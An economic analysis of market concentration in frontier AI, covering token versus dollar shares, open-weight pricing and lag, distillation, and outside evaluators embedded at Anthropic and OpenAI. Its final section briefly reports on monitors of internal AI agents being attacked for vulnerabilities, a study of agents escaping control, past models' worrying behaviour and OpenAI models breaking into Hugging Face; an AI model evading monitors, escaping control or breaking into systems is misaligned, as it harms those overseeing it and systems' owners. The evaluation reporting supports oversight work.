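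The market for applications built on these models was less concentrated. Businesses spent $19 billion on AI applications in 2025, and start-ups earned 63 percent of it, up from 36 percent the year before. Menlo counted at least 50 AI products with yearly revenue above $100 million. But five competing legal assistants may all send their requests to Claude or GPT. In programming, the largest use, Menlo estimated that Anthropic received 54 percent of spending on models and OpenAI 21 percent. Those two shares alone add over 3,350 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration.

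### Tokens or dollars

OpenRouter gives a more direct view because it records what customers do rather than what they remember. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), who work for OpenRouter and a16z, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter's traffic in *State of AI*. Over the year to November 2025, closed models handled about 70 percent of the tokens on average, Chinese open-weight models 13 percent and other open-weight models nearly 14 percent. The Chinese models' weekly share rose from as little as 1.2 percent to nearly 30 percent in some weeks.

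The open share then rose quickly. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026), written with access to OpenRouter's own records, puts it at 48 percent in mid-April 2026. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, a post by the investor Tunguz (2026) first published in June, puts it at 69 percent of one week's tokens, counting only those that could be traced to a named model. NeuronFeed's *Open-weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*, an account of Mozilla's report, says that the seven most-used models on the platform all had open weights.

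NeuronFeed calls this a dramatic reversal, which is true since late 2025, but over a longer period the open share fell before it rose. In the first week of 2024, open models handled 84 percent of OpenRouter's tokens, though the platform was then so small that a few busy customers could have shifted the figure.

Borri and colleagues found that open models earned 15 percent of the dollars spent in the April week when those models handled 48 percent of the tokens. Closed models earned the other 85 percent because customers paid about five times as much per token for them. The open share of spending had fallen by more than two thirds from 48 percent at the start of 2024.

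The choice of unit also decides whether the market became more or less concentrated. Borri and colleagues calculated the index for developers, open and closed together, in three ways:

| Share of OpenRouter's | HHI, first week of 2024 | HHI, mid-April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,765 | 1,565 |
| Tokens | 1,509 | 1,117 |
| Dollars | 1,996 | 3,436 |

OpenRouter in April 2026 was about as concentrated as a market with nine equally sized developers when measured by tokens, and about as concentrated as a market with three when measured by dollars. People could therefore use data from the same platform in the same week to argue either that AI is competitive or that it is a tight oligopoly.

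Much of the difference is due to Anthropic. Codesota's *One year of weekly token data* (2026) estimated that in the spring Anthropic had 12.3 percent of OpenRouter's tokens but 46.3 percent of its dollars. Qwen had almost the same share of tokens but less than 5 percent of the dollars. Codesota calculated the dollar shares from average prices, whereas Borri and colleagues saw what customers paid, but the pattern is the same.

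Other researchers have found a similar gap. *Economies of Open Intelligence* cites work by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue in which closed models had 80 percent of use and 95 percent of revenue.

Both units are valid, but they measure different things. Tokens show how much work people give to open models, and therefore how many have found one good enough for at least some tasks. They are a weaker measure of how much that work matters to the customer, because a token of idle role-play counts as much as a token of code for a bank. Dollars are the better guide to who will control frontier systems in a few years, because they show which developers earn the money to train their next model.

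When a customer pays an independent host to run Kimi K3, the host may keep the money, because Moonshot's licence requires a separate agreement only from large hosts. Developers therefore earn less from open models than customers spend on them.

As open models gained share, use of closed models also grew, though more slowly. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) estimates that after R1 appeared, weekly use of closed models from the four leading US laboratories on OpenRouter grew nearly fortyfold, from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens.

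Revenue is concentrated in a few products as well as a few companies. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports that the ten largest model versions took 88 percent of OpenRouter's paid revenue in a typical week. The match with Menlo's 88 percent is a coincidence. In early 2025 a single version, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had more than 80 percent of that revenue. Leading versions rarely keep such a position for long.

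### Whom OpenRouter leaves out

Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter carried about 2 percent of the world's AI tokens in the spring of 2026. Its customers are not a random sample. Zhang and colleagues describe them as mostly application developers who want to be able to switch models. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and anyone who uses ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini through the official apps.

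These gaps probably make open models look more popular than they are. Someone who signs up for a service that offers hundreds of models is more likely than most people to try a cheap one from an unfamiliar company. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives another reason to expect a skew: OpenRouter attracts use of models that customers can't easily reach through an interface elsewhere.

OpenRouter's data undercounts the use of open models in one respect. It records only the requests OpenRouter passes on, so it misses everyone who runs an open model on their own machines, such as a Swiss canton with Apertus or a hobbyist with llama.cpp. Nobody knows how many tokens these users generate. Probably few of them run the largest models, given how much hardware K3 needs.

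Aubakirova and colleagues call OpenRouter a representative view of how people use language models, and it does cover dozens of suppliers and draw more than half of its use from outside the United States. But its figure for open models in late 2025, about a third of tokens, is much higher than Menlo's estimate of 11 percent of business use. Part of the gap arises because Menlo measured spending rather than tokens, and much of the rest probably comes from differences between the two sets of customers.

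Consumers are harder to count because each company reports its users differently, but the number of tokens Google processes gives some idea of the scale. Google said in May 2026 that it was handling 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, about 32 times as many as OpenRouter. Borri and colleagues used that figure to estimate a world total of 5 to 7 quadrillion. By that estimate, Google alone would have 46 to 64 percent of all AI use, enough to make the market highly concentrated whatever the other companies' shares.

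That comparison needs care because Google's total covers all its products, including search, where a person may get an AI answer without having chosen Google's model over another. The estimate of the world total is also rough, because it relies on estimates for the other large providers. Still, a company with billions of users can make its model one of the most used in the world even if people don't choose its chatbot over rivals, and no open-weight developer can easily copy that advantage.

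### Who makes the models people download

Downloads come closer to measuring what open-weight advocates hope for, since anyone who downloads a model can keep it. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, the largest study of them, covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Several of its authors work for Hugging Face, which gave them access to internal records.

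Raw download counts are misleading, so the researchers cleaned them. They counted at most one download per user per day, because automated systems often fetch the same files repeatedly. They dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which removed more than half of the models on the site but only 2.4 percent of the downloads. For many of their results, they also counted only downloads of models less than a year old, because some software automatically fetches old models for testing even though hardly anyone still uses them.

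Download counts also depend on who gets credit when someone adapts another developer's model. If a volunteer compresses a Qwen model and a thousand people download the compressed version, those downloads could be credited to the volunteer or to Alibaba. The study credits whoever adapted the model in some results and the original developer in others.

Before late 2022, the American companies Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40 and 60 percent of downloads, and the top 100 developers had more than 90 percent. The index was highest in this period. On the study's scale of 0 to 1, it started in 2021 at around 0.3 for countries and 0.6 for developers, or 3,000 and 6,000 on the usual scale.

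After Stability AI and its partners released the image generator Stable Diffusion, thousands of people began publishing their own versions of it. Concentration fell, most steeply in early 2024. Developers outside the top 20 increased their share of downloads from 20 percent to more than half. Companies' share fell from about 70 percent before 2023 to 37 percent in 2025, while the share going to individuals with no listed organisation rose from 17 to 39 percent.

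In 2025 concentration began to rise again, this time around Chinese developers. DeepSeek and Qwen together accounted for 14 percent of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. China's share reached 17.1 percent, passing the United States (15.8 percent) for the first time. The researchers suggest that the market may be starting to consolidate again around these two developers.

The study lists the shares of the ten most-downloaded developers for that year, and the squares of those shares add up to about 460. All other developers could add at most another 100 or so, since none had a larger share than the tenth. That puts the concentration index below 600, equivalent to at least 17 developers with equal shares, so the market was far less concentrated than in 2021.

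That calculation understates the influence of the original developers. lmstudio-community, the largest name on the list with 16.4 percent, converts other developers' models into formats that are easier to run. Crediting those downloads to the companies that trained the models would probably raise the index, but it would hide the converters' position in the market. Three such groups together had more than 22 percent of recent downloads, which fits Lee and colleagues' finding that home users depend on whoever adapts a model to their software.

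The study's main limitation for questions about frontier AI is that most downloads are of models unlike frontier systems. In 2025 half of the downloads were of models with 406 million parameters or fewer, while K3 has almost 7,000 times as many. Only about a fifth of downloads were of models that generate text, and the rest included image generators, speech tools and programs that sort documents. So the fall in concentration shows that many people can publish useful small models, but it provides little evidence about how many can train a large one.

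Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use, as the researchers acknowledge. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers counts the same as a student who downloads it and never opens it. The download records end in August 2025, before most of the growth in open models' share of OpenRouter traffic.

### What competition authorities have found

Competition authorities have paid more attention to the ties between companies at different layers of the AI industry than to any company's share of tokens or downloads. In a 2024 update on its review of foundation models, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) identified more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It worried that companies that control chips or data could restrict rivals' access to them, that companies with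 many customers could steer those customers towards their own AI, and that the partnerships could strengthen both kinds of power.

In a separate investigation of cloud computing, which ended in July 2025, the CMA found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of UK customer spending. Even at 30 percent each, the two companies contribute 1,800 points to the index, not counting Google.

In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff reported on Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The cloud companies received a share of the developers' revenue or equity, and some rights to be consulted or to exercise control. The developers agreed to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to change suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information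 about developers they compete with. The staff did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

The index cannot measure ties like these, because it treats every company as either fully independent or fully merged. When two companies merge, the index rises by twice the product of their percentage shares. In Menlo's figures, counting Google and Anthropic as one company would add 2 × 40 × 21, or 1,680 points, and take the business market from 2,770 to 4,450. Under US guidelines, a merger that adds more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market is presumed harmful.

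Google and Anthropic are separate companies that compete for many of the same customers. In 2024 the CMA concluded that Google's partnership with Anthropic had not given it enough influence over Anthropic for merger rules to apply. The CMA also declined to open full investigations of Amazon's partnership with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI. It found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but did not control it. The lower score is therefore the right one under merger law, even though Google, one of Anthropic's largest competitors, also invests in it and rents it computing power.

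## Whether open weights limit the power of the leading companies

A company with a large market share has little power over customers who can easily switch to something almost as good and much cheaper. Market share alone therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can charge what they like. Open-weight models limit these companies' power only if customers are willing to switch and developers keep publishing open-weight models close to the frontier.

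### How a free substitute should hold down prices

Suppose an open model can summarise contracts, and a host spends 50 cents on chips and electricity for every million tokens it produces with the model. The host has no training costs to recover. If it charges $2 per million tokens, another host can download the same weights and charge $1, and a third can charge 80 cents. Competition should push the price down to running costs plus a modest profit.

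A closed developer can charge the price of an open model plus whatever its own model's advantages are worth to the customer. If the open model costs about $0.50 per million tokens, the developer of a closed model that is no better at summaries can't charge much more than that for summaries. But if the closed model also drafts contracts better, and a law firm values the better drafting at $3 per million tokens, the firm will pay up to about $3.50. That limit rises when the developer improves its model and falls when an open model catches up.

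The limit open models place on prices also differs between customers. A student might leave at 60 cents while the law firm stays at $3.50, and a developer that charges everyone the same price may prefer losing the students to lowering it. Similarly, a brand-name drug can keep a high price after cheap copies appear because some patients and doctors stick with it. Open models can therefore save many people money without forcing the leading companies to cut their prices.

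### What happened to prices in 2025

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tested much of this with daily prices and token counts from OpenRouter, test scores from the firm Artificial Analysis, and records of which models companies used on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Two of the four economists who wrote it work for Microsoft and one for Amazon, and both companies sell access to models.

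Hosts entered the market quickly. The number of inference providers on OpenRouter rose from 27 around the start of 2025 to 90 by December, and most of the newcomers ran open models. But competition among them was uneven. Fourteen open models had ten or more hosts, while 137 had only one. Other companies could have offered those 137 models at a lower price, but none had.

The economists Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis estimated that open models cost about 87 percent less than closed models with the same score. They fitted an equation to 152 models that predicts the logarithm of a model's price from whether it is open, its score, the length of text it can handle and other features. The coefficient for open models was −2.00, so an open model cost e^−2.00, or 13.5 percent, of what a similar closed model cost. Other versions of the equation gave discounts of 85 to 91 percent. The economists put the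 discount at about 90 percent in the version of their paper published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026.

The discount is smaller for the strongest open models, which need more hardware. In September 2026, Mozilla found that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader and cost 60 percent as much. On August 16, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla calls the first list-price rise for an open model. Other companies that host a model don't have to match its developer's price, so such a rise should last only if their costs are high too.

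The leading companies did not respond to cheap open models by cutting the prices of models already on sale. Weighted by use, prices changed in 10.5 percent of weeks for open models and 0.9 percent for closed models. Most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were available. Anthropic's customers got a better model for nearly the same price when Claude 4 Sonnet followed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but competition from OpenAI and Google could explain that improvement even if open models had no effect.

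The price of a given level of ability still fell steeply. Demirer and colleagues estimate that matching GPT-4 cost about a thousandth as much after two years. Mozilla estimates a sixtieth after 45 months, so the size of the fall seems to depend heavily on which cheap models count as equal to GPT-4. Customers mostly used the savings to buy better models. In January 2025, the median token on OpenRouter came from a model that scored 0.30 on the economists' scale. By the end of the year, it came from one that scored 0.44, while the average price per token stayed roughly level.

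### Who switched

Despite the discount, open models handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025 and again in December. The economists write in their introduction that the share stayed below 30 percent, but their weekly figures reach 45 percent in August. The share then fell as customers started using Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap closed model from xAI. Closed developers can evidently win on price when they choose to. Open models have since overtaken closed ones on OpenRouter in tokens, though not in spending.

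Anthropic's customers seemed especially reluctant to switch to other companies' models. When the company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, and use of other major models fell little. If customers had seen those models as close substitutes, the new Claude should have taken more business from them.

No company led for long in 2025. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of tokens at some point in the year, and none of the ten most-used models in December had existed in February. This turnover limits any one company's power, but open models did not cause most of it, since the lead passed between closed developers.

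A company that spreads its work over several models can move some of it if one supplier raises prices. Few companies on Azure spread their work this way. In mid-2025, just over half used a single model in a given month, and most of the others used one model for more than 90 percent of their work. The economists think the companies in this second group were trying out other models rather than relying on them. Azure had a limited selection at the time, mainly OpenAI's models, and its records don't include what the same companies bought elsewhere.

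### Two estimates of how customers respond to price

Two studies of OpenRouter seem to disagree widely about the price elasticity of use, which is the percentage change in use that goes with a 1 percent change in price. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 1.11 (ignoring the minus sign, since use rises as price falls), so a 10 percent price cut would increase use by about 12 percent. Aubakirova and colleagues found that a 10 percent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07.

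Demirer and colleagues measured how many more tokens of an open model, such as DeepSeek V3, a host sells when it cuts its price and other hosts of the same model don't. The weights are identical, so a difference in the model can't explain the change. Aubakirova and colleagues instead compared different models, from the cheapest Qwen to GPT-4, and reported a correlation without trying to isolate its cause. Expensive models tend to be better, and many people use them for that reason, which hides much of the effect of price.

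Demirer and colleagues' estimate of elasticity depended heavily on what they compared. It was 0.55 when they pooled all the open models, 1.08 when they compared only hosts of the same model, and 1.11 when they also allowed for lasting differences between hosts.

For sellers of identical weights, 1.11 is surprisingly low. If customers cared only about price, a host that undercut its competitors by 10 percent would take nearly all their business. But some hosts are several times faster than others, and many customers probably don't compare prices every day. OpenRouter's software also favours cheaper hosts unless the customer chooses a specific host, so part of the response to price is automatic. Hosts compete on price, but less than in the contract example.

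Neither study measured how many customers would leave Anthropic for an open model if Anthropic raised its prices, which would be the best guide to its power. Some of the customers a host gains by cutting its price come from other hosts, so a general price cut would increase total use by less than an elasticity of 1.11 would imply. The economists think the short-run elasticity for the whole market is probably below 1. If so, a price war would reduce the sellers' combined revenue, which gives the leading companies a reason to avoid one.

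### The savings customers pass up

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, the economists Nagle and Yue (2025) estimated how much customers could save by switching to open models. Nagle also works for the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. For every closed model in use on OpenRouter in the summer of 2025, they looked each week for an open model that was cheaper and did better on a standard test. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for example, scored 67 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions and cost $2 per million tokens, while one of Alibaba's open Qwen models scored 75 percent and cost 18 cents.

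If everyone with such an alternative had taken it, spending on OpenRouter would have fallen by 57 to 80 percent, depending on the test and on how the economists chose among several suitable open models. They applied the middle figure, 70.6 percent, to the whole market for access to models, which they estimated at $35.1 billion for 2025. This gave $24.8 billion in forgone savings, or between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion under other assumptions. They estimated that people who did use open models saved between $350 million and $1.23 billion.

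The $24.8 billion is a rough figure. OpenRouter had less than 1 percent of the market, so the calculation magnifies any difference between its customers and everyone else. The calculation also keeps prices fixed, although OpenAI would probably cut its prices if most of its customers tried to leave. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that customers could get some of the savings by moving to a newer, cheaper closed model.

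The calculation also assumes that the tests measure everything customers care about. Nagle and Yue don't believe this, and treat the forgone savings as a measure of how much customers value things the tests miss. A customer may have spent months adapting its prompts to one model, or may want a supplier it can sue. The economists also met organisations that mistakenly thought using an open model would expose their data to competitors, or that a Chinese-trained model would send queries to China even when it ran on their own machines.

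Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers suggests that running open models is a bigger obstacle than their quality. Computing costs were a challenge for 27 percent and security or compliance for 26 percent, while 17 percent said the models did not perform well enough. But closed models have advantages that a single test score can miss. In expert-graded professional work, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which implies that graders would prefer Fable's work about 63 percent of the time.

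Both studies also leave out some of the customers who may have benefited most from open weights. According to the investment firm Activant Capital, OpenRouter does not host fine-tuned models, which account for 95 percent of the tokens that the inference provider Fireworks processes. A company that has adapted an open model to its own work may no longer need a closed one for it, and OpenRouter's figures would not show that change.

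### How far open models trail

Researchers measure the capability lag by finding the date when a closed model first reached an open model's score. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. No better open model had appeared by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a stronger open model, so two careful estimates can differ by weeks.

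Epoch AI averages out such variation with an index that combines many tests. The average gap on this index is eight points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Scores for individual models are uncertain, and Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 is about eleven points wide.

Mozilla used data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. This length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so open models' 4.4-month lag means that closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long. When a closed model can manage twelve-hour tasks, the best open one can manage about seven-hour tasks. Mozilla also estimated that the length doubles every 3.9 months for open models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but small errors in either rate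 would change that forecast a great deal.

Open models' measured lag is longer on tests with private questions. In *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, open models did worse on eight tests with private questions than on nine with public ones, perhaps because some developers had trained their models on public test questions or similar material.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
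|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo, December 3, 2026 | 177 days |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

Ergo is the best American open-weight model, so a customer who won't use a Chinese one has to accept a lag of about six months instead of three. The lag can also be different for particular skills, such as hacking.

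Open models gained most of their ground before 2025. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, gave Llama 2 a score of 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an older model. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 against GPT-4o's 95.5. Nagle and Yue found that on the science questions, open models took an average of 27 weeks to catch up in early 2024 and 13 weeks in early 2025. The gap has not kept shrinking at that pace. Epoch AI estimated it at three months in an earlier version of its analysis and now estimates it at four.

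A four-month lag gives a closed developer about that long to charge for a new ability before a free model offers something similar. Customers who need only last year's abilities can save a lot of money by switching to an open model, but those who always want the best model have no open alternative, because closed models have improved again by the time the open one arrives. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, describes them as being in "perpetual catch-up" while closed models take on more valuable tasks. This would explain how prices for any given ability could collapse while Anthropic's revenue multiplied.

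These lags are also counted from the day a closed model goes on sale. As Raschka notes, the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Open weights can't restrain what a company does with a model before releasing it.

### Why companies open and close their models

Free open-weight models restrain the leading companies only as long as someone has a reason to fund their development. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of how open a developer will choose to be, with openness ranging from published guides and tools to downloadable weights.

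A start-up might build a legal assistant on one developer's model, knowing that a rival's model will arrive next year. The more the developer discloses, the more cheaply the start-up can adapt the model now. Some of what the developer discloses will also help the start-up adapt the rival's model later. But the start-up will also learn the first model's quirks, and much of that experience will be useless if it switches models.

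If this experience is worth little, the developer can't afford to keep the start-up, so it discloses everything to encourage use and charges a high fee while it can. If the experience is worth more, the developer keeps the high fee but discloses less to make leaving harder. If the experience is worth a great deal, the developer cuts its fee so that the start-up uses the model heavily. The start-up then becomes so used to the model that the developer can safely disclose more again.

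A law requiring full openness could backfire. A developer that had been charging a start-up a low fee to keep it as a customer might expect to lose it anyway and so raise the fee. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" when the harm outweighs the benefit of easier switching. The trap can disappear if the start-up's experience carries over to other models.

The theory fits Alibaba, which charges for running its Qwen models, better than it fits Meta, which charged most users nothing for Llama. Xu and colleagues mention Meta's policy changes as a reason to study the question but do not test their theory against those changes.

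Meta may have kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026 simply because it finally had a model worth selling. Muse Spark scored about 155 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 156 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Kimi K2.6, an open model that Moonshot released twelve days later, scored about 152. These scores are too uncertain to rank the three models firmly, but Meta was clearly near the frontier.

But Meta had been near the frontier before. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the frontier when Meta gave it away in July 2024, closer than Kimi K3 was two years later, so Meta's position in the race can't be the whole explanation. Its costs may have mattered too, since a company that spends more on each model has more reason to want revenue from it.

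Meta had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic when it returned to open weights in August 2026. *Open Language Models*, an October lecture (Lambert, 2026), lists Muse next to Llama among the open-weight families. Publishing weights makes sense for a company that is behind, because it loses few sales by doing so and makes it harder for the leaders to charge high prices. Once the company catches up, it has a reason to stop, even though its free model would then restrain the leaders most.

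Amazon has a steadier reason to publish weights, as it did with Ergo on December 1, 2026. It sells cloud computing and has invested in Anthropic, so it can profit whether customers choose open-weight or closed models.

### Distillation as a shortcut

Followers can catch up faster through distillation, which means training a model on the leader's answers. If the leader charged $50 per million tokens of output, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $100,000, while training a frontier model costs tens of millions of dollars or more. The follower still needs a capable model to start from and the computers to train it, but it avoids some of the leader's trial and error.

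Closed developers can also distil their own models. Nagle and Yue suspect that small, cheap models such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite are distilled versions of larger ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of doing this, and Alibaba denies it. Both have a commercial interest in the outcome, because Alibaba's Qwen competes with Anthropic's Claude and a finding against Alibaba would strengthen the case for restricting Chinese models.

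Outsiders would struggle to settle such a dispute. The company that sells access can see the requests but not what the customer later did with the answers. The accused developer knows what it trained on but, like most open-weight developers, keeps that data secret. Similar answers are weak evidence of copying, because the web is full of text that Claude and other models wrote, and a developer can train on it without sending Claude a question. A short lag between releases doesn't prove copying either. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro 64 days after Fable 5.1, but it may have learned from Anthropic's model or may already have been close behind.

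If distillation explains much of the open models' progress, the leading companies have more control over their competition than the lag suggests. They could make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts, hiding the reasoning behind their models' answers or limiting access to known customers. Each of these measures would also inconvenience some honest users, who could switch to rivals with freer access. A company could prevent distillation of a model completely by never selling access to it, but then it would have to find another way to pay for the training.

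## Who oversees the leading companies, and what outsiders learn from open weights

Open models put no competitive pressure on a system that its developer keeps to itself. Only someone who can see inside the company can restrain what it does with such a system. The leading companies are accused of answering to nobody, and whether that is true depends on who outside them can examine their models and records, who can publish the findings, and who can stop a release. In the autumn of 2026, outsiders got a much closer view of Anthropic and OpenAI, but none of the evaluators with that view can stop either company.

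### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", comparing them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. On October 15 the company announced that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. So the company wants outsiders to see the material and publish their conclusions.

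According to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, six METR employees now have desks and computers at Anthropic and see roughly what its own risk assessors see. They can watch how Anthropic trains a model and how its safeguards operate, which nobody can learn by testing the finished product. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged documents and, in most cases, the design of its models. Its stated reasons are that METR also works with competitors, that leaking design details would be risky, and that those details seldom matter to a risk assessment.

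Anthropic gives most evaluators less than this. At the lowest of its three access levels, the company chooses what they see and must approve what they publish. METR has the highest level and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can still make it remove certain kinds of information. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company decides whether a passage falls into one of those categories. METR may then tell readers how much access it had and whether it thought a cut was justified.

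An auditor also has a reason to go easy on a client that pays it. METR took no payment for its autumn assessment of Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work. It says a pooled fund or a government should eventually pay, but no such fund exists yet.

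### What METR published, and what Anthropic removed

METR's first reports after the announcement came from work begun under earlier terms. On October 20 it reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. That report had concluded that the company's models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR agreed, but said the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to do that much damage. It doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk.

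METR had also read the private version of the risk report, which described worrying behaviour by past models and how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. These examples convinced METR that the monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested, and METR urged Anthropic to publish four of the points it had withheld. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic had the right to block the review or cut any part of it, but did neither.

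It did make cuts to the next one, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. The answer is relevant to the fear of a coup by insiders, which depends on one company pulling far ahead. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal records, including test scores for unreleased models, but did not ask to use those models.

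METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported this as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's claim covers only well-specified tasks, where someone can check the answer. The estimate is also uncertain. Scores on an index that combines many tests rose 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. According to Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this from continuing over the next year.

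Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the remaining evidence was weak, such as informal Slack polls in which staff said the best internal model made them, on average, about twelve times faster at their own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

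That may be true, and it is a safety reason as well as a commercial one. But outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more without seeing the evidence. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this report, a broader right than it now claims for the team in its offices. METR has not yet shown what it can publish under the new terms.

The assessment still revealed something the public could not have found out. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*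 (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed it.

Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so METR may not have changed Anthropic's mind. METR's influence was clearer in May, when METR (2026) criticised the support Anthropic gave for its conclusions in an earlier report on automated research and said it expected the company to revise the public version.

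### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges (2026) argues firmly in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also houses some AI laboratory staff. Gyges thinks rules like those for accountants would force METR to withdraw from auditing Anthropic. Gyges also considers METR too small to do the audits and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

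METR's record is a partial answer to this. It wrote that its host's risk was low mainly because the host's models were limited, which an evaluator too friendly to criticise would be unlikely to write. In another exercise, METR says, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But the objection about authority still stands, because Anthropic could end the arrangement if it disliked a report enough, and METR could then do no more than say that this had happened.

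Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody yet knows how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, so an evaluator's verdict is worth little unless other scientists can examine the evidence behind it. With that evidence, they could disagree with the evaluator and more easily spot one that a company had hired for being agreeable. Cotra thinks METR came close to this standard in August, when it investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. She thinks a careful reader of that report could interpret the incident about as well as METR could, while readers of the November report were in a much worse position.

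Companies can let outsiders publish findings without heavy cuts. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risk that AI agents inside the companies might escape control. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The subject may explain the lighter cuts, since evidence about how to speed up research is more useful to a competitor than evidence about this risk.

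### OpenAI's assessors and the model it shelved

OpenAI followed Anthropic in mid-November with agreements for four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) sets out the terms. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication.

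Four assessors using different methods are less likely to miss a risk than one assessor. But METR now works inside both companies, and few people can do this work. If METR misjudged a risk at one company, it might well misjudge the same risk at the other.

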